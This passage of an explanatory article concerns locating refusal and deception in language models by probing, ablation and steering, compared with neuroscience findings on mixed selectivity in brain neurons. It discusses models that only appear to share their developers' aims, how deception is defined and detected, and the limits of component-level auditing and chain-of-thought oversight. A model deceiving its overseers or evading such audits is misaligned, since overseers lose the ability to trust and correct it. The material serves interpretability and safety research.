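# Locating safety-relevant computation in networks whose components serve many functions

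## What it means to locate a computation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and alter the internal parts of neural networks to explain how the networks produce their outputs. Much of their work is localisation, the search for the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. For AI safety, the behaviours of most interest are refusal, in which a language model turns down a request, and deception, in which it misleads the person it is dealing with. Developers usually test for both by prompting a model and reading its answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that safety measures based on behaviour alone fail against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. A possible complement is component-level auditing, which means checking a model for unwanted behaviour by inspecting or testing its internal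 parts one by one.

Suppose such an auditor reports finding "the refusal neurons" of a model, or "the deception heads". (A neuron is a network's smallest computing unit, and an attention head is a larger unit that moves information between words.) The auditor might mean that the refusal neurons are active when the model refuses, that the model cannot refuse without them, that switching them on makes it refuse, or that refusing is all they do. The phrase suggests all four claims, but each needs its own evidence, and some can be true of a part while others are false. This happens easily in networks whose parts do several jobs. Many neurons in the brain's higher areas respond to mixtures of task variables, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Language models seem to represent more features (properties of the input or of the computation) than they have dimensions, which researchers call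 superposition.

### Refusal and deception

An auditor has to define a behaviour before looking for the components that produce it. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) defines refusals as cases where a model declines or fails to carry out the user's instructions in full. This includes both cases where the model cannot do the task, perhaps because it lacks a tool, and cases where it should not. Safety auditors care mostly about the second kind.

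Even then, researchers must choose whether to classify a response by what the model says it will do or by what it provides. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses what the model provides, because models sometimes declare a refusal and then supply the material anyway, or agree to help and then withhold it. The paper sorts responses into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance, and subdivides non-compliant responses by whether the model gives no reason or cites lack of capacity, policy or ethics. Across 16 models and 200 harmful prompts, 17% of responses complied fully and 4% partially. The choice affects localisation because a researcher who counts phrases like "I can't help with that" is searching for the parts of the network that produce the phrase, which may not be the parts that withhold the content.

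Deception is harder to define, because a lie and an error can be the same sentence. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia is mistaken if it has no better information, but it is lying if it represents Canberra as the capital and says Sydney to mislead someone. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) recounts how some philosophers came to require intent because the older definition of deceiving, causing someone to believe what is false, includes honest mistakes. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) likewise defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false.

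Intention and belief are both hard to establish in a machine, so some researchers drop one of them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) leaves out intention and looks only for statements that the model believes to be false. It treats a model as believing a statement if, for example, the model predicts some body of training text well and could not do so without having absorbed that statement. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) leaves out belief and looks for observable behaviour that could mislead. This is easier to score, but a confident mistake can be counted as deception. Explicit exclusions can prevent some of these false alarms. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) excludes ordinary errors of fact or reasoning, openly harmful advice and abandoned plans to deceive. It also excludes a mere contradiction between a model's reasoning and its answer, since a slip could explain it.

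The phrase "the deception heads" is ambiguous, because those attention heads might represent what is true, represent the aim of misleading, or just help write the false answer. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who apply neuroscience's levels of analysis to AI, distinguish the representation of the true state of the world from that of the intention to deceive, and ask whether such representations are in particular parts of the system or spread throughout it.

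### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for each token it keeps a running list of numbers, often thousands of entries long. Researchers call this list the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and the model's layers then take turns reading it and adding to it. After layer *L*, the stream holds

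*h*(*L*) = *h*(0) + the sum of everything that layers 1 to *L* have added,

where *h*(0) is the starting encoding. The model predicts the next token from the final total.

Each layer has two kinds of parts that write to the stream. Attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's, so a name early in a sentence can influence a much later word. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token separately, using thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and writes multiples of the result back to the stream. The weights are numbers that determine how strongly each part reads and writes. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers that the parts compute for a particular prompt.

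Localisation looks feasible because components add their outputs to a running total, so a researcher can work out what a single head contributed and subtract it. This also complicates localisation, because later components take the total as input and any of them may respond to what an earlier one added.

The residual stream has no natural units either, because the architecture doesn't single out any of its entries. A feature may therefore lie along a direction, a fixed pattern across many neurons or entries that researchers treat as a single axis, rather than line up with one entry.

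### Tools for reading and changing a network

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. They might collect activations from honest and dishonest answers, label them, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups.

Ablation removes the contribution of a component or a direction to see what changes. To ablate a head, a researcher can set its output to zero or replace it with a reference value, such as its average over other prompts. To ablate a direction *w*, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation *h* that lies along *w*. If *w* has unit length, the result is *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*, and the part of *h* orthogonal to *w* is unchanged.

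Steering adds a direction to the activations to change behaviour. Researchers commonly compute this direction, *v*, by subtracting the average activation on prompts the model answers from the average on prompts it refuses. On a later prompt, they replace the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A related method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another.

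These methods require the researcher to pick the property or part in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its own list of candidates. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large list, and each entry on the list is called a latent. Training penalises the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. It also penalises the total activity of the latents, so that only a few are active on any given token. Researchers then read the passages that activate a latent most strongly and give it a label. The label is a hypothesis about what the latent does, which they still have to test by ablating the latent or steering with it.

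### Readable, necessary, sufficient, specific

A behaviour is *readable* at a place if a probe there can predict it. This is the weakest claim, because the probe may be using information left in the stream by earlier processing that no later part uses, or detecting something that merely tends to accompany the behaviour. Barez and colleagues accept using probes to detect that information is present and to suggest hypotheses, but they list evaluating a model's alignment or safety from probing results as an inappropriate use.

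The other claims require intervention, and the survey defines a score for each. A set of components is *necessary* to the extent that refusals disappear when a researcher ablates it. For example, if a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests before the ablation and 18 after it, the necessity score is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. Ablating a random set of the same size gives a baseline, because ablating almost any large enough set will damage a model's behaviour. A set with a low score may still contribute to refusals, since another pathway may produce them when the set is ablated.

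A high score does not by itself show what a component does. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, the psychologist Richard Gregory gives the example of a radio that howls when someone removes a part. The radio howls because it is now a different system, in which all the remaining parts work under changed conditions, not because it has lost a howl suppressor. Likewise, if a model starts producing dangerous instructions after a head is removed, the head's job was not necessarily to suppress them.

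A set is *sufficient* in the strict sense if the behaviour survives when the researcher replaces everything outside the set with reference values. If the model in the example still refuses 45 requests under that treatment, the sufficiency score is 45/90, or 0.5. In a looser sense, a set is sufficient if switching it on, by patching or steering, produces refusal while the rest of the network keeps running. Steering experiments show only this looser sufficiency, since other parts of the network may still do most of the computing. Barez and colleagues report that, in practice, a circuit (a subset of components, with their connections, that accounts for a behaviour on a given task) is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

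A set is *specific* if it contributes little to behaviours other than the target. The specificity score is the effect of ablation on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested, including the target. If the ablation that lowered refusal by 72 points also lowered arithmetic, translation and coding by 24 points each, specificity is 72/144, or 0.5.

A kitchen's circuit breaker shows how a part can pass the other tests and fail this one. A meter on the breaker shows a jump in current whenever the kettle is heating, so the kettle's state is readable there. Opening the breaker stops the kettle, so the breaker is necessary. If the kettle's switch is left on, closing the breaker starts it again, so the breaker is sufficient in the looser sense. But the fridge, the oven and the lights are on the same breaker, so it would be wrong to call it the kettle breaker,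 though someone who had only watched the kettle might do so.

Testing a few more behaviours does not always show whether a component is specific to one of them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the chip in an early games console, which engineers understand completely. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped every game. Some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but they were not specific to that game. The chip's transistors implement simple functions such as addition, which any program might use. Some seemed specific only because so few games were tested, and an auditor's specificity score is likewise only as reliable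 as the list of other behaviours tested.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three language models of seven to eight billion parameters. In one model, removing five selected heads damaged arithmetic with clock times much more than other kinds of task. Restoring the most important head's normal activation across the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Although these results made it a good candidate for a time-addition head, it was carrying the general context of the prompt, with no sign of an instruction to add. When Quirke copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control where the copied activation came from a prompt with the same operation as the target.

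A short list of high-scoring components can also mislead, because components that matter for nearly everything will top the list whatever the question. In a test on a small model reported in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), 24 of 476 components accounted for 91% of a cue's effect on the model's answer, 2.85 times as much as a matched random set. For the model's explanation of its answer, 24 components again stood out, at 2.42 times random, but the researchers could not show that these components carried the identity of the cue.

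### The choice of unit

How specific a set of parts looks also depends on the size of the parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual neurons. For each task, they compared the damage from ablating its own circuit with that from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The ranges below span the results from the two methods they used to identify important units.

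| Unit | Extra accuracy lost when the ablated circuit is the task's own | Median share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's common circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 to 5.4 points | 78 to 89% |
| Neurons | 27 to 29 points | 4 to 5% |

With large units, the same components recur across examples of a task, but they are also used in other tasks. With neurons, the circuit is specific to the task, but hardly any of its neurons recur from one example to the next. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a task has no components of its own, or that it has thousands, depending on the unit. Latents did not resolve this conflict in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them, because they behaved much like neurons. The two selection methods also disagreed. With heads and blocks as units, the sets they chose for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 on a scale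 from 0 to 1, while the sets one of the methods chose for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

A computation can also be located in a direction or in the weights. A direction runs through many neurons, so it can be fairly specific even when none of those neurons is. Li and Subramani note that their results bear less directly on interventions on directions. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction found to control refusal may be one of several representations of refusal, spread over many layers and components. An edit to the weights changes how a part responds to every prompt, not just the one under study.

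The word "the" in "the refusal neurons" implies that the set is unique, which an auditor can check with little effort. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes such checks for neurons that supposedly signal a model's fabrications. One is to repeat the selection on resampled data and see whether the same neurons are selected again, with an overlap below 0.7 as a warning sign. Another is to look for neurons outside the chosen set whose activity has a correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7 with that of a neuron inside it. If more than about 30% of the chosen neurons have such a partner, the set may predict fabrications well but be only one of several sets that would.

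Researchers sometimes cannot find a site for a computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studies models that change their answer after a hint attributed to an authority. It counts the hint's effect as localised only if intervening at some site reliably and selectively changes that effect. The researchers ran seven patching tests, copying activations from runs without the hint into runs with it, and found no stable, compact site. The hint's influence may be spread widely through the model, or the tests may have been too limited to find where it acts.

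## Recordings of single neurons in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists were trying to assign functions to individual parts of a network long before anyone looked for refusal neurons. This has been especially hard in the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that helps animals plan, follow rules and hold things in mind for a few seconds. Researchers can lower an electrode into it and record when a single neuron fires while an animal performs a task. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as the position of a light. Many others respond to several things at once, and researchers found these so hard to interpret that they often left them out of their accounts.

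### Three kinds of selectivity

A neuron is selective for a variable if its firing rate changes with that variable. Suppose an experiment varies two things, *a* and *b*. Researchers can split a neuron's average response to each combination into

baseline + *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*) + *k*(*a*, *b*),

where *f* and *g* are the separate effects of the two variables and *k* is whatever remains that depends on the particular combination. A neuron has pure selectivity if it has only one of the separate effects, *f* or *g*, and no *k*. It has linear mixed selectivity if it has both separate effects and no *k*, so that its response is just their sum. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if *k* is not zero.

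*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example neuron of each kind. In the experiment, monkeys saw a white square on a screen, remembered its location for three seconds, and then compared it with the location of a second square. The two variables were a square's location and whether it came first or second.

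- The pure neuron preferred certain locations, and it made no difference whether the square there was the first or the second.
- The linear mixed neuron ranked the locations in the same order both times, but fired more overall for the first square.
- The nonlinear mixed neuron preferred some locations when the square came first and different ones when it came second. Nobody could say which location this neuron prefers without also saying which square is meant.

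Dang and colleagues sorted their neurons using analysis of variance, a standard statistical test for separate and combined effects. They called a neuron nonlinear if the combined effect was significant at the 5% level. This label depends partly on the amount of data, since the test can miss a weak combined effect in a neuron recorded for only a few trials.

Whether a neuron is labelled pure or mixed also depends on the experimenter's choice of variables. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron that responds to both the size of a reward and its probability. The neuron has mixed selectivity for those two variables, but someone who described the same experiment in terms of the value of each action might call it pure. Another review, *New insights on single-neuron selectivity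 in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022), adds that some apparently pure neurons may be mixed neurons that nobody has tested in enough situations. The transistors that looked specific to Donkey Kong in Jonas and Kording's study had also been tested in too few situations.

### A memory task with 24 conditions

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known study of mixed selectivity. It analysed recordings of 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four objects and then one of the remaining three, with a delay after each. It then took one of two memory tests, which alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. In the recognition test, the monkey watched another sequence of two objects and released a bar if it matched the first.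 In the recall test, it saw three objects together and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. The four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tests gave 24 conditions.

Most of the neurons responded to at least one of the three variables (first object, second object and type of test), and a large proportion had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One neuron responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in recall blocks and only if C had come first.

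Rigotti and colleagues then asked whether the population carried information that no single neuron's average would reveal. To check whether a neuron is selective for the type of test, researchers usually compare its average firing rate over all 12 pairs of objects in recognition blocks with its average over all 12 in recall blocks. The averages can be equal even when the neuron is informative. The two invented neurons below show how, with firing rates in spikes per second.

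| | Recognition, object A | Recognition, object B | Recall, object A | Recall, object B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Neuron 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Both neurons have an average firing rate of 6 in both recognition and recall, so neither is selective for the type of test in the usual sense. But anyone who sees both firing rates can tell which test it is, because the rates are equal in recognition and different in recall.

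To look for this kind of information in the real data, the researchers removed every neuron's average preference by adding noise to its responses until its averages for the two tests were equal. This preserved the differences between individual conditions. They then trained a decoder, similar to a probe in a language model, and scored it on trials it had not seen. On the original data, decoding accuracy had peaked near 100% for all three variables. After the removal, the decoder could still recover the type of test, with accuracy that was at chance early in the trial and rose towards the original level as the monkey had more objects to remember. The same procedure gave similar results for the first and second objects. Accuracy also rose with the number of neurons, which the researchers increased beyond 237 by copying recorded neurons and shuffling the identities of the objects in the copies.

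This is a problem for anyone who searches a network by ranking its individual parts. A researcher who scored each altered neuron by its average response to the type of test would have found no information about the type of test, although the population carried it.

### Counting dimensions

The same study measured the dimensionality of the population's activity. Each condition produces a pattern of 237 firing rates, which is a point in a space with 237 axes. The dimensionality is the smallest number of axes needed to place all the points. If three conditions produce points on a line, for example, one axis is enough. Pure and linear mixed neurons keep the dimensionality low, because a change in one variable shifts the pattern the same way whatever the values of the others. Nonlinear mixed neurons can raise it by moving points off the line or plane where they would otherwise lie.

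Noise makes the number of axes hard to measure directly, since it scatters the points in every direction. Rigotti and colleagues therefore counted what a simple readout could do with the activity. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the firing rates and answers yes if the sum is above a threshold and no if it is below. With *c* conditions, there are 2^*c* ways to assign a yes or a no to each, so 24 conditions allow about 16.8 million classifications. The number of these that a linear readout can perform grows exponentially with the dimensionality. The researchers estimated this number, *N*, by testing classifications on held-out trials, and computed the dimensionality as

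*d* = log₂ *N*,

a relation that holds when there are enough conditions. The largest possible value of *d* is the number of conditions.

While the monkeys were remembering only the first object, there were eight conditions (four objects and two tests), and the estimated dimensionality reached the maximum of eight. When they were remembering both objects, it reached the maximum of 24. The researchers also simulated a population of pure neurons with the same amount of noise, and its dimensionality stayed below eight. By the formula, the simulated population supports fewer than 256 classifications, compared with nearly 17 million for the recorded population. High dimensionality is useful because it lets many different readouts draw on the same neurons. For populations larger than 237 neurons, the estimate relied on the shuffled copies, and the researchers checked that these did not add artificial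 dimensions.

A population can also reach 24 dimensions without such disorder if each neuron responds to just one of the 24 conditions. An observer could then label every neuron. Rigotti and colleagues ruled this out by showing that a typical neuron responded in many conditions and that the neurons with the narrowest responses contributed little to the dimensionality.

The researchers then compared correct trials with errors. The monkeys made too few mistakes in the recognition test, so this analysis used only the recall test, which had 12 conditions, and the 121 neurons with enough error trials. Dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A decoder could identify both objects just as accurately on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys' mistakes did not come from forgetting what they had seen. The difference in dimensionality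 between correct and error trials remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but almost disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part.

This links nonlinear mixing to good performance, but it does not show that a loss of mixing caused the errors. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that dimensionality may fall because signals unrelated to the task disturb the neurons, and that neurons with strong nonlinear mixing are more sensitive to them. A distracted monkey might then show both lower dimensionality and more mistakes, without either causing the other. The researchers also built their population patterns from neurons recorded at different times, so they measured the fall across pooled error trials and could not observe it in the whole population during a particular mistake.

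### Evidence for and against the link to performance

Dang and colleagues did not find the same link. They classified 404 neurons in the prefrontal cortex and 654 in the posterior parietal cortex, an area further back that is active in many of the same tasks. Nonlinear mixed neurons were more common in the prefrontal cortex, but the researchers describe nonlinear selectivity as limited in both areas. Nonlinear selectivity did not differ appreciably between correct and error trials in either area, though in the prefrontal cortex it increased over a session as the monkeys got better at the task by learning where the squares tended to appear.

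Evidence for nonlinear mixing in prefrontal neurons is inconsistent. In reviewing earlier work, Dang and colleagues cite a 2021 study of their own both among the studies that found some neurons with nonlinear mixing and among those that failed to find appreciable numbers. They regard it as an open question whether any complex task requires nonlinear mixing.

Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimensionality of a whole population, whereas Dang and colleagues compared the strength of the combined effect in individual neurons, some of which had only four correct and four error trials at each of three locations. A modest difference spread over many neurons could be detectable in the population but not in a neuron-by-neuron test with so few trials. The tasks also differed. The monkeys in the 2013 study had to keep track of two objects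 and a type of test, and the information left after the researchers removed average preferences grew as the memory load increased. Comparing two locations may need less mixing. No one has tested either explanation by running both analyses on both tasks.

A study of mice supports the link, though in other parts of the brain. Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. The walls at the start were either black or white. After a delay of about a second, the mouse reached a stretch where one wall was black and the other white, and it had to turn towards the colour it had seen earlier. The correct turn therefore depended on both cues. After two to four months of training, the mice were right about 90% of the time.

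The researchers recorded thousands of neurons by imaging the calcium signals that accompany firing. Some neurons were active mainly on one of the four combinations of remembered and current cue. The researchers measured a neuron's nonlinearity by how much the change in its normalised activity between current cues depended on the remembered cue. A score of 0 means purely linear mixing, and 1 is the maximum. Neurons that mixed the two cues averaged 0.56, compared with about 0.20 when the researchers shuffled the trials. In this analysis, 640 neurons mixed the cues, 350 carried only the remembered cue, and 568 carried only the current one.

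Before mice made a wrong turn, neurons in three of the four areas recorded carried less information about which way the reward lay. The mixed neurons emerged as mice learned the task, which the researchers checked by letting untrained mice run through the same maze. Both results fit the idea that mixing helps an animal combine cues. But these neurons were in visual, parietal and retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain, so the results do not show whether the same is true in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

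Reviewers disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. Vaccari and colleagues write that recordings show linear mixing only marginally. Kaufman and colleagues, whose review shares two authors with the 2013 study, report linear mixing in multiple areas and say it is unclear how often mixing is nonlinear.

### Whether neurons fall into groups

If individual neurons are hard to label, groups might be easier. Kaufman and colleagues describe how to look for such groups. Researchers arrange the recordings in a table with one row per neuron and one column per condition, so each row is a neuron's response profile. A population is categorical if the profiles form distinct clusters and category-free if they do not. A cluster does not have to represent a single variable, since all its neurons might respond to the same mixture of variables.

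In a 2014 study summarised by Vaccari and colleagues, Raposo and colleagues found evidence against neurons forming distinct groups. Rats judged the rate of a series of flashes, clicks or both together, and reported their judgement by choosing one of two ports. Few neurons in the posterior parietal cortex were selective for only the choice or only the type of stimulus, and most responded to a mixture of the two. A linear readout could still decode the task from the population, which the researchers described as category-free.

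Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, reached the opposite conclusion for the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, a part of the frontal cortex involved in weighing rewards. The rats combined what they sensed with what they knew about the size of the rewards. As Kaufman and colleagues recount, the researchers first showed that the response profiles were less evenly spread than random mixing would produce. They then identified clusters, checked that these were stable, and found that they matched intuitive variables such as confidence, reward size and integrated value. They also identified some neurons by their wiring, and found that those sending output to the striatum, a deeper structure, carried a sustained signal for one variable, integrated value. This goes further than clustering alone because it ties a response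 profile to a physical property of the cells.

A clear cluster of neurons may still serve more than one function. Kaufman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hocker and colleagues of rats choosing between options with different reward sizes and probabilities. The neurons, also in the orbitofrontal cortex, fell into clear clusters, but all of the task variables could be decoded from every cluster. At the time of the review, nobody had tested whether this was also true of the clusters that Hirokawa and colleagues found.

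*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test so far, analysing 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. An international consortium had recorded the neurons while mice turned a wheel to bring an image to the centre of a screen. Because all the mice did the same task, differences between regions could not come from differences between tasks, as they might if separate studies were compared.

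For each neuron, the researchers fitted a model that predicted its firing from eight variables, including the side on which the image appeared, the mouse's choice, the movement of the wheel and whether the mouse was licking. This gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers. Within each region, they used a standard algorithm to divide the profiles into clusters and measured how well separated the clusters were. The algorithm finds clusters in any data, so they also ran it on artificial profiles drawn from a single distribution with the same average and spread but no real groups. If the neurons do form groups, their clusters should be better separated than those in the artificial data.

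Only primary sensory areas, such as the one that first receives visual input, passed this test. Elsewhere in the cortex, neurons within a region did not form distinct groups. When the researchers pooled several regions, clusters did appear, and they followed the large-scale organisation of the cortex. The Zuckerman Institute's article on the work, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, adds that a neuron's responses predicted surprisingly well which large module of the brain it belonged to. A module can have a recognisable role even when its individual neurons are hard to label, so whether function has a location in the mouse cortex depends on the unit examined, as it did for circuits in language models.

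Posani and colleagues also counted, as Rigotti and colleagues had, how many classifications a linear readout could perform. It could perform more than 90% of the maximum in every region, including the sensory areas where neurons formed groups, so the groups did not prevent flexible readouts. A different measure, based on how many axes account for the variation in activity, increased from sensory to cognitive regions. The two results are compatible because, according to an essay in The Transmitter, neuroscientists have no single definition of dimensionality, and the same activity can be high-dimensional by one definition and low-dimensional by another. When the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, its title had changed from "always high-dimensional" to "highly separable".

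The result is good evidence that most cortical neurons don't fall into neat functional types, at least for the variables in this task. It is weaker evidence that no such types exist. The model explained on average only 16% of the variation in a neuron's firing, so the profiles leave most of that variation undescribed. The analysis could also miss a small group defined by its wiring, like the striatum-projecting neurons in rats, among many other cells. Stefano Fusi, a senior author of both this study and the 2013 one, accepts that specialised neurons exist but calls them exceptions. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Fusi also acknowledges that neurons might behave differently in more emotional, realistic situations.

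A group of neurons can also change roles from one moment to the next. Life Science Network's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* describes a study in which Osako and colleagues had mice compare two tones and act on the result. One cluster of prefrontal neurons held the memory of the first tone during the first delay and the planned action during the second. Neurons in the parietal cortex appeared to hold only the tone. A researcher who had recorded only the first delay might have called the prefrontal cluster "tone memory neurons". Osako and colleagues think the cluster specializes in one operation, holding something in memory, and applies it to whatever content the task requires.

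### From decoding to use

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what can be decoded from neurons. Decoding a variable from a brain region does not prove that the brain uses it there, just as a successful probe does not prove that a language model uses the variable it detects. In the 2013 study, for example, the identities of both objects were fully decodable even on trials where the monkeys chose wrongly.

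Silencing a region tests whether the animal needs it. Many studies have found signals that correlate with decisions in the posterior parietal cortex. In *The rat frontal orienting field dynamically encodes value for economic decisions*, researchers used a drug to silence this area in rats that were choosing between a sure reward and a lottery. The effect on the rats' choices wore off before the drug did, and the researchers concluded that the area was not strictly necessary for the task. Zhong and colleagues had found that mice needed the area to re-sort familiar sounds into new categories, but not after they had done so, so the researchers also tested whether the rats needed it for learning. Silencing it did not impair their learning. Other areas may have taken over while it was silent, so the signals may still normally contribute to decisions, but their presence was not enough to establish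 that they do.

The causal test came out positive for another area, the frontal eye field, which helps control where the animal looks. Zhu, Shirhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Frontal Eye Field Leads a Distributed Oculomotor Circuit for Abstract Categorical Decisions*, recorded from this area and two connected ones while monkeys sorted moving patterns into categories. Activity in all three areas reflected the category, but the signal appeared first in the frontal eye field. When the researchers temporarily inactivated this area, the monkeys became worse at categorising. With the recordings alone, all three areas would have remained candidates, and timing would have been the main reason to prefer the frontal eye field.

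Silencing a whole area does not show which of its neurons matter. Kira and colleagues used light to switch off patches of cortex up to about a millimetre in radius, which affected pure and mixed neurons alike. Performance fell most when they silenced visual, retrosplenial or posterior parietal cortex. Of these three, retrosplenial cortex had the highest density of neurons that mixed the two cues, and posterior parietal cortex had the lowest, with almost none in its front part. So the mice needed posterior parietal cortex, but probably not mainly for its mixed neurons. A direct test would have to disrupt the nonlinear part of the neurons' responses and leave the rest intact. Kaufman and colleagues say the field still lacks causal experiments on nonlinear mixing.

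## The benefits and costs of mixing variables in one neuron

Neurons that mix variables nonlinearly are hard to label, but theorists argue that they are useful because they allow simple circuits to do things that pure neurons don't. A network of three neurons can illustrate both this argument and how a search that examines neurons one at a time can go wrong.

### A task that needs a mixed neuron

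In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe a mouse that learns from other mice which foods are safe. It smells either banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath, and later finds one of the two fruits. It should eat the fruit if it matches the smell and leave it otherwise. Let the context *C* be 0 for banana breath and 1 for strawberry breath, and the stimulus *S* be 0 for a banana and 1 for a strawberry. All four cases are equally likely. A downstream neuron must fire as a warning when the fruit and the smell don't match, so it must compute the exclusive or (XOR) of *S* and *C*, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

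Suppose the downstream neuron is a linear readout with two pure neurons as its inputs, one with firing rate *S* and the other with firing rate *C*. It fires if *aS* + *bC* > *t*, where *a* and *b* are weights and *t* is the threshold. To get every case right, it has to meet four conditions:

- It stays silent when both inputs are 0, so *t* ≥ 0.
- It fires when only *S* is 1, so *a* > *t*.
- It fires when only *C* is 1, so *b* > *t*.
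- It stays silent when both are 1, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. So no linear readout of *S* and *C* can get all four cases right. Thresholding *S* + *C* at 1/2 gets three right and fails only when both are 1.

Adding a nonlinear mixed neuron lets the readout get all four cases right. Let *P* = *S* × *C*, so that *P* is 1 only when the mouse finds a strawberry after smelling strawberry. A neuron can compute *P* by adding its two inputs and firing only if the total exceeds 1.5. The readout can then use *S* + *C* − 2*P*, again with a threshold of 1/2. Adding a linear mixed neuron would not help, because the readout can already form any weighted sum of *S* and *C*.

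| Fruit and breath | *S* | *C* | *P* | *S* + *C* − 2*P* | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana, banana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Silent |
| Strawberry, banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Fire |
| Banana, strawberry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fire |
| Strawberry, strawberry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Silent |

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, explain this geometrically. If all three neurons are pure or linear mixed, the activity patterns for the four cases lie on a flat surface. XOR requires the readout to separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, which no plane can do. A nonlinear mixed neuron lifts one point off the surface, so the four points form a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any two of its corners from the other two.

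*S* and *C* already determine which case the mouse is in, but *P* puts that information in a form that a simple readout can use. Fusi and colleagues compare this with the retina, which contains all the information needed to recognise an object, but only something as elaborate as the visual system can extract it.

### Screening and ablating the three neurons

Suppose a researcher who doesn't know how this network works wants to find the neurons behind the warning. An obvious first step is to correlate each neuron's activity with the warning. The correlation for *S* is exactly 0, because the warning occurs in half of the cases where *S* is 1 and in half of those where it is 0. The same is true of *C*. For *P*, the covariance with the warning is −1/8 and the standard deviations are √3/4 and 1/2, so the correlation is about −0.58. Based on this screen, the researcher would keep *P* and discard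 *S* and *C*.

Ablation shows that all three neurons are necessary, including the two that screening would have missed. If the researcher sets *S* to 0, the readout computes *C* − 2*P* and misses the mismatch in which only *S* was 1. Setting *C* to 0 makes it miss the other mismatch, and removing *P* makes it give a false warning when *S* and *C* are both 1. Each ablation lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%.

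The equal drops have different causes. Without *S*, the remaining neurons respond identically to the banana and the strawberry whenever the breath smelled of banana, so even a retrained or more complex readout could get at most three cases right. Without *P*, the remaining neurons still carry all the information, but a linear readout cannot use it.

*P* suppresses the warning in this circuit, and the negative correlation might also lead the researcher to call it a "warning suppressor", but its effect depends on its weight in each readout. A second readout could use 1 − *S* − *C* + 2*P* to signal that the fruit is safe, and there *P* would promote firing.

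The example is extreme because it has no noise and its cases are perfectly balanced. In a real network, *S* and *C* would probably each have a small correlation with the warning. Testing neurons in pairs would reveal that *S* and *C* jointly determine the warning, but 10,000 neurons form nearly 50 million pairs, and some functions depend on three or more variables at once.

### Flexible readouts and new tasks

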